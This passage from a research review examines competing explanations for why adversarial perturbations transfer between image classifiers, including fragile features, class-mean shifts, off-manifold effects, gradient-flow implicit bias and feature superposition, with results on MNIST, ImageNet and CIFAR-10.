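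Vulnerability can arise even when the data contain no fragile features. Nakkiran designed a task in which a classifier must tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel value on this task. But after a ResNet-18 had memorised 10,000 training pictures, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 fooled it on almost every test picture. Stopping the training early left the network robust. Nakkiran doesn't report whether these perturbations transfer to other networks.

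*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of weakness and uses the term "adversarial bugs" for perturbations that exploit weaknesses specific to one set of weights.

### Directions fixed by the classes

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found that some weak directions each push pictures of all kinds into a single class. They identified them by measuring how a network's decision boundaries bend near many pictures, averaging the results for each class, and picking the most strongly curved directions. Adding faint diamond stripes to a picture of a deer, for example, made the network classify it as a frog. The network also needed these directions to classify ordinary pictures, so suppressing them would make it less accurate.

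For simple classifiers, the data alone can reveal such a direction. Tramèr and colleagues took half the difference between the average pictures of two classes:

$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathbb{E}[x \mid y=+1] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid y=-1]\right)$$

Subtracting $\delta$ from every picture in the first class and adding it to every picture in the second moves both averages to the same point. A linear classifier then gives both classes the same average score, so it can no longer separate them properly. The attacker can compute $\delta$ from the two averages alone, without a surrogate.

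Tramèr and colleagues proved that such a shift also makes a more complex network misclassify some pictures under two conditions. The network's last layer must separate the classes roughly along the difference between their averages, and the earlier layers must roughly preserve the shift's direction. They tested this on handwritten 3s and 7s with a shift of length 4 (an RMSD of about 36), which sometimes left a faint trace of the other digit.

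| Classifier | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on shifted digits | Earlier layers preserve the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | No |

A perturbation computed without any network can therefore cause many errors. But it was least effective on the convolutional network, the kind most similar to those that classify photographs, and the experiments didn't include ImageNet. The shift is also the same for every picture in a class, whereas an input gradient depends on the picture.

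*A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) reaches a related conclusion without assuming anything about how training works. It proves that linear classifiers and two-layer ReLU networks often share an adversarial direction when they accurately classify similar data. Perturbations computed on the ReLU networks transfer to the linear classifiers, but not necessarily the other way around.

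### A task on which transfer fails

By slightly changing the same digits, Tramèr and colleagues showed that attacks don't always transfer between classifiers that are accurate but fragile. On ordinary 3s and 7s, FG steps of length 4 transferred between a linear and a quadratic classifier more than 60% of the time. They then altered two pixels in the centre of every digit so that the pixels had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s.

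Neither pixel reveals the class by itself, so a linear classifier can't use them. A quadratic classifier can multiply the two values, and the sign of the product always identifies the digit. Ordinary FG steps easily fooled the linear classifier, and changes to the signs of the two pixels easily fooled the quadratic one. Neither kind of perturbation transferred to the other classifier, and fooling both required combining the two kinds.

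The task is artificial, but it shows that two accurate, fragile classifiers don't always share weaknesses. They share them only if they rely on the same features, which depends on both the data and the kinds of function they can learn.

### Leaving the training data

Another explanation is that training controls a network's predictions on photographs but hardly constrains them elsewhere. Photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pictures, often described as a thin curved sheet, or manifold. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* argues that a picture pushed out of its class's distribution is hard for every network to classify correctly, which produces untargeted transfer. Targeted transfer requires moving the picture into the distribution of the chosen class.

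To apply the idea, the researchers retrained the surrogate so that its gradient $\nabla_x \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ matched $\nabla_x \log p_D(x \mid y)$, the direction that makes a picture more typical of class $y$. Stepping against this direction moved pictures further from the training data, as measured by a standard detector. Stepping along the corresponding direction for another class added visible traces of that class, such as corn on a tree frog. Both untargeted and targeted transfer improved, by up to 40%.

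Random noise also moves a picture away from the training data, but it fooled Liu and colleagues' networks far less often than an FG step of the same size, so the direction of the step must matter too. Separate networks also choose the same wrong label far more often than chance, which would be unlikely if training did not constrain their predictions outside the data at all.

Networks strongly favour some classes even on pictures unlike their training data. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave an MNIST network 10,000 pictures of noise, it assigned more than 98% of them to some digit with a probability above one half. It labelled 45.3% of these as 5s and none as 8s. If separately trained networks favour the same classes, they could make the same errors on such pictures, but we would still need to explain why they favour those classes.

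Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) make almost the opposite claim in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*. They argue that different networks' boundaries agree near the sheet of natural pictures and diverge away from it, and that multi-step attacks transfer badly because they drift off the sheet. Their method pulls the perturbed picture back before computing each gradient, with operations ranging from resizing to cleaning with a diffusion model. It also trains the starting perturbation to work on many variants of the surrogate. The method improved ten existing attacks against a range of victims.

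The two papers may conflict less than they seem to, because a picture can fall outside the distribution of tree frog pictures and still be close to natural pictures in general. Their success rates don't settle the question, because resizing also smooths a perturbation, and averaging over variants of a surrogate can improve transfer for reasons unrelated to the manifold.

### Why gradient training finds fragile solutions

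Some theorists attribute the weak directions to the training algorithm. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) studies two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In the settings it covers, training produces a network that small perturbations can cause to misclassify inputs, even though robust networks that fit the same data exist. This happens because gradient flow favours large margins relative to the size of the weights, and every network that meets the conditions for this is fragile in those settings.

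A linear classifier gives an idea of how this happens. Take $m$ training pictures with $d$ values each, all perpendicular to one another and of length $\sqrt{d}$, with labels $y_i = \pm 1$. The smallest weights that give every picture a margin of 1 are

$$w = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i x_i, \qquad \|w\|_2 = \sqrt{\frac{m}{d}}$$

so the boundary is $\sqrt{d/m}$ away from each picture. With 388 pictures of 150,528 values, that is about 20, or 5% of a picture's length. A classifier that picks the label of the nearest training picture would need a step of about 274, which is half the distance between two pictures.

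The weights combine all the training pictures, so a small step can work against all of them at once. Because the weights depend only on the data, every classifier trained this way has the same weak direction. If the two classes are equally large, that direction runs between the class averages and is the one Tramèr and colleagues used.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks, where a single perturbation, apart from its sign, fools every network that gradient flow might converge to. This is the most direct theoretical explanation of transfer so far. However, the proof covers only simple networks and restricted kinds of data, and its perturbation works for every picture and every network, which is much more universal than anything Liu and colleagues saw on ImageNet. *Feature Averaging* (2024) attributes the weakness to another tendency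 of gradient descent, called feature averaging.

### Features that share too little space

In 2025, two papers proposed that fragility comes from how networks store information. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The directions for different features then can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature partly activates or suppresses others.

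Suppose a network stores evidence for classes A, B and C as arrows of length 1 in a plane, at 0, 90 and 150 degrees. A picture contains evidence of 1.0 for A, 0.8 for B and none for C, so A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.8. Adding 0.2 of evidence for C raises B's score to 0.90 and lowers A's to 0.83, because the arrows for A and C point in nearly opposite directions. The network now predicts B, although the evidence for A is still the strongest. In a second network with C's arrow at −30 degrees, the same change raises A's score and lowers B's, so the perturbation doesn't transfer.

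Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best attack for simple linear networks of this kind. To push a picture from class $j$ to class $k$, the attacker should change the evidence for each class $i$ in proportion to

$$w_i \cdot (w_k - w_j)$$

where $w_i$ is the arrow for class $i$. In the example, this is about 1.37 for C and 1 for B, so adding evidence for an unrelated class works better than adding evidence for B itself.

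The researchers then trained small networks on an artificial task and varied which inputs tended to occur together. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starting points arranged their arrows differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. This rose to 33% when each input was linked to one other, and to 98% when a common pattern linked all of them. In networks with enough dimensions to keep all the classes perpendicular, the researchers found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts.

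This is unusually clear evidence that the data can determine whether weaknesses are shared, but the transfer rates come from the artificial task. For real pictures, Stevinson and colleagues trained small vision transformers and compressed their final representation into fewer dimensions. On CIFAR-10, the arrangement of the class arrows predicted an attack's side effects on other classes with a correlation of 0.89 at two dimensions, but only 0.16 at ten. The two-dimensional version was much less accurate (59% compared with 89%). The researchers describe superposition as sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

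Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause. In small artificial networks, more superposition made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, they could test only whether adversarial training reduced superposition, and they had to use an indirect measure. They also found that pictures altered by a multi-step attack activated 2.8 times as many features in the network's last stage as clean pictures did, while pictures altered by a single sign step activated only 2% more than clean ones. If superposition explains single-step attacks, the number of active features doesn't show it.

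Salvatore and colleagues found that a network's classes fill nearly all the dimensions of the picture space, which they call "exponential misalignment". In ImageNet networks, too, a class spans over 130,000 of the 150,528 dimensions. In CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, the pictures that match a string of gibberish span about as many dimensions as those that match "a photo of a bedroom". The argument concerns one network at a time, so although it suggests that two networks both have errors close to a picture, it doesn't explain why those errors would lie in the same direction.

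### What the explanations predict

The explanations overlap, but they make different predictions about how long the step must be, when it transfers and which wrong label it produces.

| Explanation | Step length | Transfer | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar linear weights | Any step past the boundary keeps working | Strong between all accurate networks | The same for all networks |
| Fragile features | Short, since the features are faint | Strongest between networks that learn the same features | The class whose features the step adds |
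| Class averages | About half the distance between the averages | One shift works for a whole class | The class the shift points to |
| Leaving the data | Long enough to leave the class's distribution | Untargeted much easier than targeted | Little agreement |
| Superposition | Shorter when more features share the space | Depends on how similarly networks arrange features | Depends on which features overlap |

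Liu and colleagues' ImageNet tests contradict the strict linear prediction about step length, since ResNet-152 sometimes returned to the correct class as the step grew. Agreement on labels between networks is high on MNIST, as similar linear weights would suggest, but only moderate on ImageNet. The ImageNet agreement is too low for the networks to share one linear classifier, but too high for their labels outside the training data to be independent.

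The fragile-features explanation predicts labels best, because new networks trained on the relabelled pictures learned the class that the perturbation aimed for. It is less clear why chosen labels almost never transferred between single ImageNet networks in 2016, but transferred in 52% to 83% of Nakkiran's ordinary attacks. The difference may arise because his networks had the same design and only ten classes, and his attacks took several steps. A single step may also add too little of the chosen class's features to outweigh the rest of the picture.

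If weaknesses come from the training data, networks trained on the same pictures should share more of them. Mamede and colleagues found this among their deepfake detectors, though sharing a network design also increased the overlap. They suggest that networks of the same design may have similar boundaries close to a picture, while common training data may lead even networks of different designs to rely on the same fragile cues. They didn't measure the boundaries or the cues directly.

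The amount of sharing also depends on how the networks were trained. Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared which parts of a picture different classifiers are most sensitive to. The similarity was close to zero between ordinary networks, and between ordinary and adversarially trained ones, but clearly positive among adversarially trained networks. Among the adversarially trained networks, a basic multi-step attack transferred about as well as OPS, one of the most elaborate attacks. This may be because adversarial training discourages networks from using fragile features, so robust networks have fewer features to use and are more likely to depend on the same ones.
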